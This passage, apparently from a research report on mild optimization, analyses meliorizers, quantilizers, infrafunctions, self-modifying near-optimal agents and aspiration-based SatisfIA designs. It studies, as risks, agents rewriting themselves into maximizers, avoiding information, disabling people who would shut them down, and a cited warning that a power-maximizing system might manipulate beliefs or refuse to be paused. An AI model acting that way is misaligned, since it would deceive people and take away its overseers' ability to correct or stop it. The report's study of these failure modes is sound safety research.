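According to Arbital, the meliorizer, which switches only to policies with higher expected utility, is reflectively consistent but probably not reflectively stable. Suppose a meliorizer has a 95 percent chance of painting the car pink, expects to reach 98 percent by continuing its search, and learns that a maximizer would reach 99.9 percent. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 could ignore the maximizer. Under its rule, the meliorizer would switch to the maximizer, so it is even less likely than a satisficer to stay mild.

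A meliorizer may be unable to tell whether a rewrite is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no computable procedure for accepting updates can both reject every update that isn't an improvement and accept every one that is. The obstacle is self-reference. A candidate program could compute whether the procedure will accept it, then perform better than the current program only if it will be rejected. If the procedure accepts this candidate, the update isn't an improvement, and if it rejects the candidate, it misses an improvement. Randomizing the decision with a bounded chance of error doesn't avoid the problem.

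Designers can recover a guarantee by fixing a finite number of candidates and a limited test for each. The agent can then check every candidate, but it learns only which one scores best on the test. The same paper shows that a series of accepted updates can raise the test score while the true score falls. A meliorizer could likewise record repeated improvements in U while V declined.

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves when a self-modifying learner keeps a distribution-free guarantee, meaning that its performance on enough examples reliably predicts its performance on new cases, wherever the cases come from. The learner keeps this guarantee exactly when all the models it could ever adopt, taken together, have bounded capacity (roughly, a limit on how complicated a pattern they can fit). A meliorizer that may always move to a larger model has no such bound.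 Designers could impose one, but it would protect the agent's learning and not its mildness, because a maximizer limited to small models also satisfies the condition.

### Why an agent would remove its own randomness

The two notions are harder to apply to quantilizers, because a quantilizer samples its actions from γ's top fraction, as ranked by U, instead of approving or rejecting them. It rewrites itself only if it samples an action that does so. If γ is modeled on human behavior, it contains almost no such actions, since people can't edit their decision rules and aren't quantilizers to begin with. But the rule itself doesn't favor quantilizing. If γ gave equal probability to replacing the agent with a quantilizer and replacing it with a maximizer, a quantilizer would prefer whichever ranked higher on U. If every action in γ were a self-rewrite, the quantilizer would always rewrite itself.

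A more general objection applies to every design that randomizes. The expected utility of a mixture is the average of the utilities of its parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[U]=\sum_a P(a)\,U(a)\;\le\;\max_a U(a),$$

and the two sides are equal only if every action with positive probability is optimal. In the example with 1,000 actions, a 0.01-quantilizer would gain 4.5 units of U by always taking action 1,000. Judged by U, the randomness buys nothing, because U leaves out the hidden cost that the randomness is there to guard against. An agent that imitates the spread of a person's behavior, or one that samples under a KL penalty, has the same incentive to stop.

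A quantilizer doesn't act on that incentive directly, because it draws actions from γ instead of comparing averages. The objection applies if a more capable system uses U to evaluate its own design. One critic of Armstrong's post argued similarly about satisficers, saying that an agent will see any restraint outside its utility function as an unnecessary imposition and eventually ignore it. He compared such an agent to a man who wants as much money as possible and lives under the rule of law, but can stop the law applying to him whenever he likes. The natural remedy is to make the restraint part of the goal.

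### Scoring by the worst utility function

An infrafunction does this by replacing the single function U with a set $\mathcal V$ of utility functions, any of which might be the true one. The agent gives each distribution over actions the score it would have under the least favorable member of the set:

$$F(P)=\min_{V\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}[V(a)].$$

Quantilizing follows in four steps.

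1. *Mixing can now help.* For any two distributions P and Q and any weight w between 0 and 1,

$$F\bigl(wP+(1-w)Q\bigr)\;\ge\;w\,F(P)+(1-w)\,F(Q).$$

An adversary can pick the worst V for each of P and Q when it faces them separately, but it has to pick one V for both when it faces the mixture.

2. *The designers state what they believe about errors in U.* They assume only that the average error under the reference policy is small, so $\mathcal V$ contains every V with $\mathbb{E}_\gamma[|U-V|]\le k$.

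3. *The adversary spends the whole error on one action.* It does the most damage by lowering V on the action with the largest ratio P(a)/γ(a), which gives

$$F(P)=\mathbb{E}_P[U]-k\,\max_a\frac{P(a)}{\gamma(a)}.$$

4. *The agent maximizes F.* For any given cap on the ratio, the quantilizer has the highest expected U. So whatever cap turns out to be best, a quantilizer attains the highest score.

Suppose actions A and B have stated utilities of 10 and 9. The reference policy takes each half the time, and its expected hidden cost is at most 1, so the adversary can put a cost of 2 on one action or divide it between them. Always taking A guarantees 10 − 2 = 8, and always taking B guarantees 7. An even mix has an average stated utility of 9.5 and loses exactly 1 however the adversary divides the cost, so it guarantees 8.5. Switching from the even mix to always taking A would therefore gain half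 a unit for an agent that scores itself by U but lose half a unit for one that scores itself by F.

However, the agent randomizes only if k is above 0.5, because A alone guarantees 10 − 2k and the even mix guarantees 9.5 − k. If its designers tell it that U is accurate enough to put k below 0.5, it switches to taking A every time.

It also matters how the designers measure the error. Suppose they limit a power mean of the error, for some exponent j ≥ 1:

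$$\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\,|U-V|^{\,j}\,]\bigr)^{1/j}\le k.$$

For j above 1, the best distribution has the form

$$P(a)\;\propto\;\gamma(a)\,\max(U(a)-b,\,0)^{\,j-1}$$

for some threshold b. As j falls to 1, every action above b gets the same boost, which is the quantilizer. At j = 2 the boost grows in proportion to the distance above b, and as j rises without limit the agent becomes a maximizer over the actions γ takes. The table works this out for the two actions, with k = 1 each time.

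| What the designers assume about the error | How often the agent takes A | Guaranteed utility |
|---|---|---|
| Its average size under γ is at most 1 | 50% | 8.5 |
| Its root mean square under γ is at most 1 | 79% | 8.63 |
| It is never larger than 1 | 100% | 9 |

The connection also runs the other way. Any score on distributions that satisfies the inequality in step 1, and a mild continuity condition, is the worst case over some set of utility functions. For the KL penalty that developers use for chat models, $\mathbb{E}_P[U]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|\gamma)$, the set consists of every V with

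$$\mathbb{E}_\gamma\bigl[e^{(U-V)/\lambda}\bigr]\le 1,$$

which assumes that large overestimates are exponentially rare under γ. An agent that scores itself this way also wants to keep its randomness, although the penalty permits enormous ratios. So it is fairly easy to make randomness survive reflection. Whether the result is safe depends on whether the assumption about errors is true.

The geometric mean of several nonnegative utility functions satisfies the same inequality as a worst-case score. For example, one candidate goal might give A a value of 1 and B a value of 0, while another does the reverse. Either action alone then has a geometric mean of zero, but an even mix scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. An agent using this score tosses the coin as a compromise between the two goals, with no adversary involved.

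### Standing by the draw

The agent might reconsider once the coin has landed. Suppose it decided to take A on heads and B on tails, and the coin comes up tails. If it scores its options from scratch, B guarantees 7 and another toss guarantees 8.5, so it tosses again. The same comparison favors another toss after heads, so the agent keeps tossing and never takes A or B.

The infrafunction proposal avoids this by changing how the agent updates its goal. After a history h, the agent scores a plan $\pi_h$ for what to do next by

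$$F_h(\pi_h)=\min_{V\in\mathcal V}\Bigl\{\Pr(h)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_h}[V\mid h]+\Pr(\text{not }h)\,\mathbb{E}[V\mid \text{not }h]\Bigr\}.$$

The new second term measures how well each candidate V does in the histories that did not happen, given what the agent would have done there. After tails, the agent therefore takes into account that it would have taken A after heads. Taking B makes A and B equally likely overall, which scores 8.5. Tossing again would make A three times as likely as B overall, which scores 8.25, and taking A scores 8. So the agent takes B, even though B looks worse on both U and its separate guarantee. After heads, taking A scores 8.5 and tossing again scores 7.75.

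The theorem on dynamic consistency generalizes this. For any environment, any history and any fixed behavior in the other histories, an agent that continues by maximizing $F_h$ scores at least as high on its original F as one that switches to maximizing anything else, including an ordinary utility function. This holds because $F_h$ assigns each continuation the score that F assigns the whole policy containing it. So the agent never has a reason to rewrite itself as a maximizer of some single V after seeing how things turn out.

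The drawback is that the right action now depends on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. The agent neglects utility functions that are doing well in other branches and works on those doing badly, so it has to keep track of both. The example has only one other branch, but an agent that has made a thousand such tosses has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 of them.

Updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, has the same feature. Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport prove a related result for updateless agents that maximize expected utility. If the world rewards an agent only for its outward behavior, then for every policy that involves rewriting itself, some policy behaves identically without any rewriting. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The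 proof uses only a ranking of whole policies, so it should extend to rankings by worst-case score. But it allows the agent to be indifferent about rewriting itself, which is not enough for stability.

The three authors find the result unsatisfying because a realistic agent can't settle its whole policy in one calculation and has to trust later decisions that it can't yet predict. An updateless agent that optimizes one decision at a time needs the further assumption that its decisions are well coordinated. In their example, someone asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice in between. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. If the agent thinks it probably presses red the other time, it presses red, and it would gain by becoming an agent that plans both choices together.

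### Whether the bound hides the difficulty

One reply to the infrafunction argument is that the bound on average error assumes away most of the problem. If the average error under γ is at most k, an ordinary quantilizer that chooses a whole policy once is already stable, because the harm bound covers disastrous rewrites as well as disastrous successors. The agent could also sample its actions one by one, each conditional on the earlier ones, and end up with the same distribution.

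Suppose γ rewrites itself as an unrestrained maximizer once in a thousand cases, with a loss of a billion units each time. This alone adds a million to γ's average error. If the designers set k at 1, the agent concludes that such a rewrite can lose at most 1,000 units, and it may well rewrite itself if the stated gain is large enough. Dynamic consistency doesn't prevent this, because the theorem compares policies by F, and F contains the mistaken bound. The agent can approve of its goal at every step and still choose the rewrite as a good way to pursue it.

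The reply also proposes a different definition of stability. An agent with some protection against flaws in U, such as randomization, is stable if it almost never follows a plan that gets around that protection indirectly. On this view, wanting to keep the same goal whatever one observes is neither necessary for stability nor closely related to it. The usual definition, that an agent wouldn't want to change how it reasons, is broader. Causal decision theory is unstable under it, for example, because an agent that counts only the causal effects of its choices will want to change if it expects to meet a predictor who rewards agents for passing up a sure gain. The narrower definition doesn't apply to that agent, which has no such protection.

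The narrower definition seems more useful for mild optimization, because designers want to preserve the limit on how hard the agent optimizes and can accept changes to its reasoning that leave that limit intact. But this definition does not show how to establish the bound, which requires a γ whose dangers the designers can estimate.

The reply credits infrafunctions with one practical advantage. A real agent needs to choose its next few actions without first working out the consequences of every possible policy. If its set of utility functions includes some that assign very low values to unfamiliar states of the world, the agent can reject a rewrite while planning, as soon as it sees where the rewrite leads. It also has a reason to give any successor the same habit of randomizing, because the same worst-case calculation favors randomness for both. A set defined only over policies saves much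 less work, because the designers would have to work out the consequences of most policies before they could prove the bound.

### Near-optimal agents that rewrite themselves

A mild agent falls short of the best available result on purpose, and this can make self-modification dangerous. An earlier proof showed that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself if it judges rewrites by its current utility function. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked whether this holds for agents that are only close to rational.

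Their agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and values each step a factor d less than the one before, with d below 1. The most it can expect from any point on is 1/(1 − d). It counts as near-optimal if its choice is worth at most ε less than the best choice. Without self-modification, an agent that is near-optimal in every situation never loses more than ε of its future utility. If it can rewrite itself, its expected loss from step t onward can be as large as

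$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{d^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-d}\right).$$

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. At the start, the agent counts a loss of x at step t as only $d^{\,t-1}x$, so a rewrite that ruins the distant future can count as a loss of less than ε. The agent at step t bears the full loss. Tětek and colleagues construct agents whose losses come within a factor of d of this limit.

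They found that other imperfections don't get worse with time. An agent that optimizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, or slightly wrong beliefs about the world, never mistakes a rewrite that spoils its performance for an improvement. The table shows the limits for d = 0.99 and an error of 0.01 of each kind. With this value of d, the most an agent can expect is 100.

| Agent | Limit on loss at step 1 | At step 459 | At step 918 |
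|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal in every situation, cannot rewrite itself | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Near-optimal at the start, can rewrite itself | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Perfect optimizer, utility wrong by up to 0.01 per step | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Perfect optimizer, each prediction wrong by up to 0.01 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

The last row shows that a constant loss may still be a very large one. An agent that makes small errors about what each action will lead to can lose most of what it could have gained from the first step, because the errors accumulate over a long future. (The true worst case may be half the figure shown.)

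These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't suggest that every near-optimal agent would deteriorate like this. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself at any time at no cost, that its utility function neither rewards nor punishes rewriting, and that nobody corrects it. Telling the agent that it is imperfect might not help, because it could make the same errors when reasoning about its own imperfection.

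The result matters most for satisficers that accept anything within ε of the best option, because their rule is the paper's definition of near-optimality. The rule doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent takes, and in the worst case it takes the one that ruins its own future. A 0.01-quantilizer in the thousand-action example is also near-optimal, since it always chooses an action within 9 units of the best. But because of the ratio bound, it rarely makes ruinous rewrites if they are rare enough under γ.

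The deterioration also need not lead toward harder optimization. An agent that rewrites itself into one that does nothing loses all its utility without becoming more dangerous, so it fails the usefulness requirement. Regular correction would slow the decline considerably. In the example, the limit is still only about 0.027 at step 100, so if people restored the original rule every 100 steps, and the restored agent was again near-optimal, the loss would stay close to its initial value.

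## Agents that aim for a target range instead of a maximum

The designs considered so far limit an agent by comparing it with a reference policy. Designers can also put the limit into the goal, by asking for an expected utility inside a range. A plan then fails if it produces too much U or too little.

### Expected utility between two thresholds

*Agents that don't become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) describes agents that maximize f(E[U]), where E[U] is the expected utility and f rises over some values and falls over others. In the simplest case, f is 1 when E[U] lies between two thresholds and 0 otherwise. Such an agent is a satisficer with an upper limit as well as a lower one.

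The function f must apply to the expectation, because an agent that maximizes E[f(U)] is an ordinary maximizer and, like the agent with a capped utility, never stops checking its result. Suppose instead that the agent needs an expected utility between 0.8 and 1, where U is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A plan with a 90 percent chance of success meets this goal completely. If the agent then lowers its estimate to 89 percent to allow for a faulty sensor, it is still in range and has no reason to check again.

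Armstrong's example has three actions, which set U to 0, 5 and 10. The agent needs an expected utility strictly between 4 and 6. Someone removes one action at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. If it decides beforehand which action to take from each possible pair, it has eight deterministic policies.

| Order of preference | From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 0 and 10 | Expected U |
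|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 5, then 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 |
| 10, then 0, then 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 5, then 10, then 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 5, then 0, then 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0, then 10, then 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0, then 5, then 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| None (circular) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| None (circular) | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Only the circular policies hit the target. One of them takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. A utility maximizer ranks the actions, and no ranking produces these choices. (A maximizer that valued all three actions equally might happen to make them, but it would have no reason to avoid the six policies that miss.)

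### Rewriting itself and avoiding information

A one-sided satisficer can always accept becoming a maximizer of U, but an upper threshold can rule this out. In the example, maximizing U gives an expected utility of 8.33, so an agent that turned itself into a maximizer would overshoot its target range.

The agent may still rewrite itself as something else, though it doesn't need to when the actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. It can wait until it sees the pair, take 5 if 5 is available, and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10, which gives an expected utility of 5 every time. But suppose the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11. The circular policies still average 5. If the agent waits and must choose between 0 and 4, it can't get an expected utility above 4, so its rule no longer determines which to take. If it would take 0, its expected utility before the draw is below 4, because it expects less than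 6 from each of the other two pairs. It therefore gains by binding itself in advance to a circular policy. According to a reply under Armstrong's post, the design is highly unstable and will usually turn into something else very quickly.

Such an agent may also avoid learning things, unless it can rewrite itself beforehand to ignore the information. The discussion under the post describes an agent that wants its confidence in some claim to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and a video that would show whether the claim is true. If the agent's confidence is already 0.5, it does best not to watch. If its confidence is 0.3, it could have an unreliable witness watch the video and describe it vaguely. Its expected later confidence must still be 0.3, so it can't be sure of getting into the range, but it could arrange a 20 percent chance of ending at 0.5 and an 80 percent chance of ending at 0.25.

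One commenter suggested that the agent might shut itself down to keep its expected utility in range, like a satisficer that must never fall below its threshold. The commenter wondered whether this would be desirable if the aim is an AI that limits itself. It would be undesirable in an agent that needs to notice when its plan is going wrong.

### Hitting the middle by mixing extremes

Armstrong concedes a more basic failure, which is that the range stops the agent from following an extreme plan every time but still lets it mix an extreme plan with a useless one. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally likely actions, suppose the designers ask for an expected utility between 855 and 865. The table shows three ways the agent can comply. As before, one unknown action has a hidden harm of 10,000, so γ's expected harm is 10.

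| Policy | Expected U | Largest ratio to γ | Expected harm if action 1,000 is the bad one | Worst-case expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take action 860 | 860 | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Take action 1,000 with probability 0.86, otherwise action 1 | 860 | 860 | 8,600 | 8,600 |
| Draw at random from actions 721 to 1,000 | 860.5 | 3.6 | 36 | 36 |

The third policy is a quantilizer with q = 0.28. All three policies meet the goal equally well, so under Armstrong's rule the agent has no reason to prefer the quantilizer.

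A commenter proposed that f should also take the variance of U into account. Limiting the standard deviation to 100 would exclude the mixture, whose standard deviation is about 347, but allow the random draw, whose standard deviation is 81. However, always taking action 860 would also pass the limit because it has no variance, and it would be disastrous if action 860 were the bad one.

### Passing a target down to each step

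Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research leads SatisfIA, a project that designs agents around target values and ranges, which it calls aspirations. One example is a climate-management system whose task would be to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP, instead of maximizing some function of the two. The project distinguishes this from satisficing because a satisficer still has an objective for which more is better, which isn't true of temperature. Below, U stands for the total of the quantity the designers want to control.

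A simple way for an agent to hit a target on average is to choose randomly, at the outset, between the policy with the highest expected total and the policy with the lowest. An agent asked to restore the pre-industrial temperature might then choose randomly between causing a runaway greenhouse effect and causing an ice age. The project's basic algorithm instead decides one step at a time.

1. Working backward from the end of the task, the agent computes the lowest and highest expected total it can still reach from each state and after each action.
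2. It gives each available action a target. This is the current target if the action can still lead to it, and otherwise the nearest value the action can reach.
3. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one and one whose target is no lower, and randomizes between them so that the average equals the current target.
4. Once it sees the result, it sets a new target at the same relative position in the range it can now reach.

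Suppose a household robot should bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, where it can buy three or six apples. It can take a bus, which reaches the market in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings it home with nothing. Or it can stay at home. Walking can yield 3 to 6 apples on average, the bus 2 to 4, and staying home 0. If the robot considers only walking and staying home, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples. If it considers the bus, it takes the bus for certain, because the bus can yield 2.5 apples on average. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot gets to the market, its new target is therefore a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It buys three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. Since it reaches the market two times in three, the average is again 2.5.

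The expected total is guaranteed to equal the target if the target is feasible at the start and the agent's model correctly predicts the results of its actions. The proof works backward from the last step, using the facts that randomizing preserves the average over actions and rescaling preserves the average over results. A similar algorithm keeps the expected total inside a target interval.

Letting the target move also deals with the case that gave Armstrong's agent a reason to rewrite itself. With actions worth 0, 4 and 11 and a target of 5, the reachable average before the draw runs from 1.33 to 8.67, and 5 is halfway between them. The agent's new target is therefore halfway between the values of the two actions it faces, which is 2 for 0 and 4, 5.5 for 0 and 11, and 7.5 for 4 and 11. It can reach each of these targets by randomizing, and they average 5.

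Step 2 has a weakness. When an action can't reach the current target, the action's own target falls at one end of the range, and an agent that takes the action behaves like a maximizer or a minimizer from then on. Designers could reduce this problem by computing the ranges from two moderate policies instead of the most extreme ones.

### Several quantities at once

Real tasks usually involve more than one quantity. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes a method in which designers specify a convex set (one with no dents or holes) of acceptable averages for these quantities. For example, a shopper might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The method never combines the quantities into a single score.

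With several quantities, the set of reachable averages can have a complicated shape. Dima and colleagues replace it with a simpler shape inside it, whose corners are the results of a few reference policies. These policies are computed for the task and, unlike γ, are not assumed to be safe. Two quantities need three reference policies, whose results form a triangle, and d quantities need d + 1. At each step, the agent picks one candidate action freely and one in the direction of each corner. It shifts and shrinks the target set to fit what each candidate can reach. It then randomizes among the candidates so that the average stays inside the current target set, giving the free choice as much probability as possible.

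This method takes far less computation than quantilizing over whole policies, because planning time grows only linearly with the number of possible transitions and polynomially with the number of quantities. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, so they measured it in random environments with ten steps and about a million possible endings. Over 1,000 runs for each number of quantities d from one to eight, the average number of attempts stayed below 2d + 1, or 17 for eight quantities. The experiments tested how much computation planning takes, but not whether the resulting behavior was safe.

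The guarantee also assumes a finite task in which the agent observes everything relevant and never returns to an earlier state. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* sketches a way to handle larger problems by dividing a task into a hierarchy of subtasks.

### Choosing among policies that hit the target

Many policies usually hit the target, and the project's case for safety depends on how the agent chooses among them. Heitzig doubts that choosing uniformly at random is enough, because dangerous ways of meeting a goal may not be rare. Turner's counting theorem supports that doubt. The agent therefore scores candidate actions by general safety criteria that don't require a description of human values.

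One criterion, the disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if it malfunctioned. It is the largest entropy the agent could give to the sequence of future states, and it follows the recursion

$$H(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{H(s,a)},$$

where H(s, a) adds the uncertainty about what action a leads to and the average disordering potential of the states that follow. If one choice remains among 1,000 actions with different, certain results, H is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. With two such actions it is 0.7. An agent that prefers low values avoids positions from which it could do many different things. Another criterion is the KL divergence from a default policy, perhaps one learned by watching people, which brings back something like γ.

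Simple criteria for discouraging extreme actions can fail. In one of the project's examples, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can gain or lose at most six a day. When Heitzig's team kept the agent's target near the middle of what it could still reach, the agent gathered six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, and then rested. A rule that kept each day's change small made it do nothing for four days and then gather two, six and six. With the two rules added together, it still gathered six on the first day. Both rules were based only on the next step, while the team's later criteria, such as disordering potential, take the whole future into account.

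Even a better criterion is another imperfect objective, so Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing it outright. They draw candidate actions with probability

$$P_{\text{cand}}(a)\;\propto\;e^{-\beta L(a)},$$

where L(a) is a weighted sum of the criteria and β sets how strongly the agent prefers low values. This makes β a kind of mildness parameter, but nobody has derived a harm bound from it.

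### Whether the agent still maximizes something

Critics of the project have questioned whether "not maximizing" means anything. They argue that if an agent never lets others lead it through a circle of trades that leaves it worse off, some utility function will describe its choices. Heitzig replies that this is true but trivial. For any deterministic program, one can define a function that is 1 for the output the program gives and 0 for every other output, and the program then "maximizes" that function. But one must know the program to construct the function, and the program itself never searches for the maximum. Whether an agent searches for extremes is what matters for safety. The reply is mostly convincing on that test, although the basic algorithm does compute the policy with the highest expected total to find out what is feasible.

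Another critic thinks the real problem is conflicting goals, because an agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still disable people who would shut it down. Heitzig would set the required probability of success well below 100 percent, so that the agent gains nothing by removing the last obstacles. He also thinks a powerful system should refuse a task like this one, and he describes aspirations as a possible ingredient of safety, not a complete plan. Lowering the required probability doesn't help much if every plan with even an 80 percent chance of success is extreme, so designers still have to choose modest targets.

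Heitzig's later work returns to a soft form of maximizing. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that an AI system should softly maximize a measure of people's power to achieve a wide variety of goals. The paper tests the idea in a small grid world and calls for independent attempts to break it. It warns that such a system might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused or destroyed, when this would increase human power overall. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) adds a concern for distributing power fairly and gives the same warning.

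### Testing target ranges against the five requirements

*Bounded expected harm.* Neither Armstrong's agents nor the aspiration-based ones limit the ratio to γ, so neither satisfies the harm bound. Designers could add the ratio bound as a further condition. In the thousand-action example, a policy that averages 860 must have a multiplier of at least about 3.6, because the quantilizer gets the most stated utility for any given multiplier. With a multiplier of 100, any target up to 995.5 is possible. Aspirations can also limit harms that designers can name. Dima and colleagues show how to set a minimum probability for each desirable event and a maximum for each undesirable one. For example, a painting robot might have to finish the car with probability at least 0.95 and injure someone with probability at most 0.001. These limits are absolute and need no reference policy.

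*Robustness to unknown costs.* That limit doesn't protect against harms nobody has specified. A target range also doesn't fix a faulty measure. If a robot must make a block look slotted to its cameras nine times in ten, it can still meet that target by holding the block in the wrong place, where it only looks slotted.

*Usefulness.* Both designs are useful by the report's definition whenever the target is feasible and above γ's average. If γ succeeds at a task once in a million tries, designers can set the target at a 90 percent chance of success, provided some policy achieves it. A quantilizer would need a multiplier of 900,000 to reach that chance. These two designs avoid the multiplier only because they give up the harm bound.

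*No incentive to create stronger optimizers.* An agent with an upper threshold has a reason not to hand full control to a maximizer of U, which would overshoot the threshold. But it could build one with probability one half and do nothing otherwise, or build a maximizer of some other goal that leaves U in range. The guarantee about the expected total doesn't discourage such plans, though the safety criteria might. The SatisfIA team has left out of the project's scope a rule against causing other agents to maximize.

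*Reflective consistency.* Armstrong's agent approves of its own rule when its actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, but may not when they are worth 0, 4 and 11. An aspiration-based agent with a correct model expects to hit its target by keeping its current rule, so it can approve of that rule. But it could just as well approve of a successor that hits the same target by gambling between extremes, so the design isn't reflectively stable. The project instead assumes that designers hard-code the decision algorithm, which works only as long as the agent can't change it.
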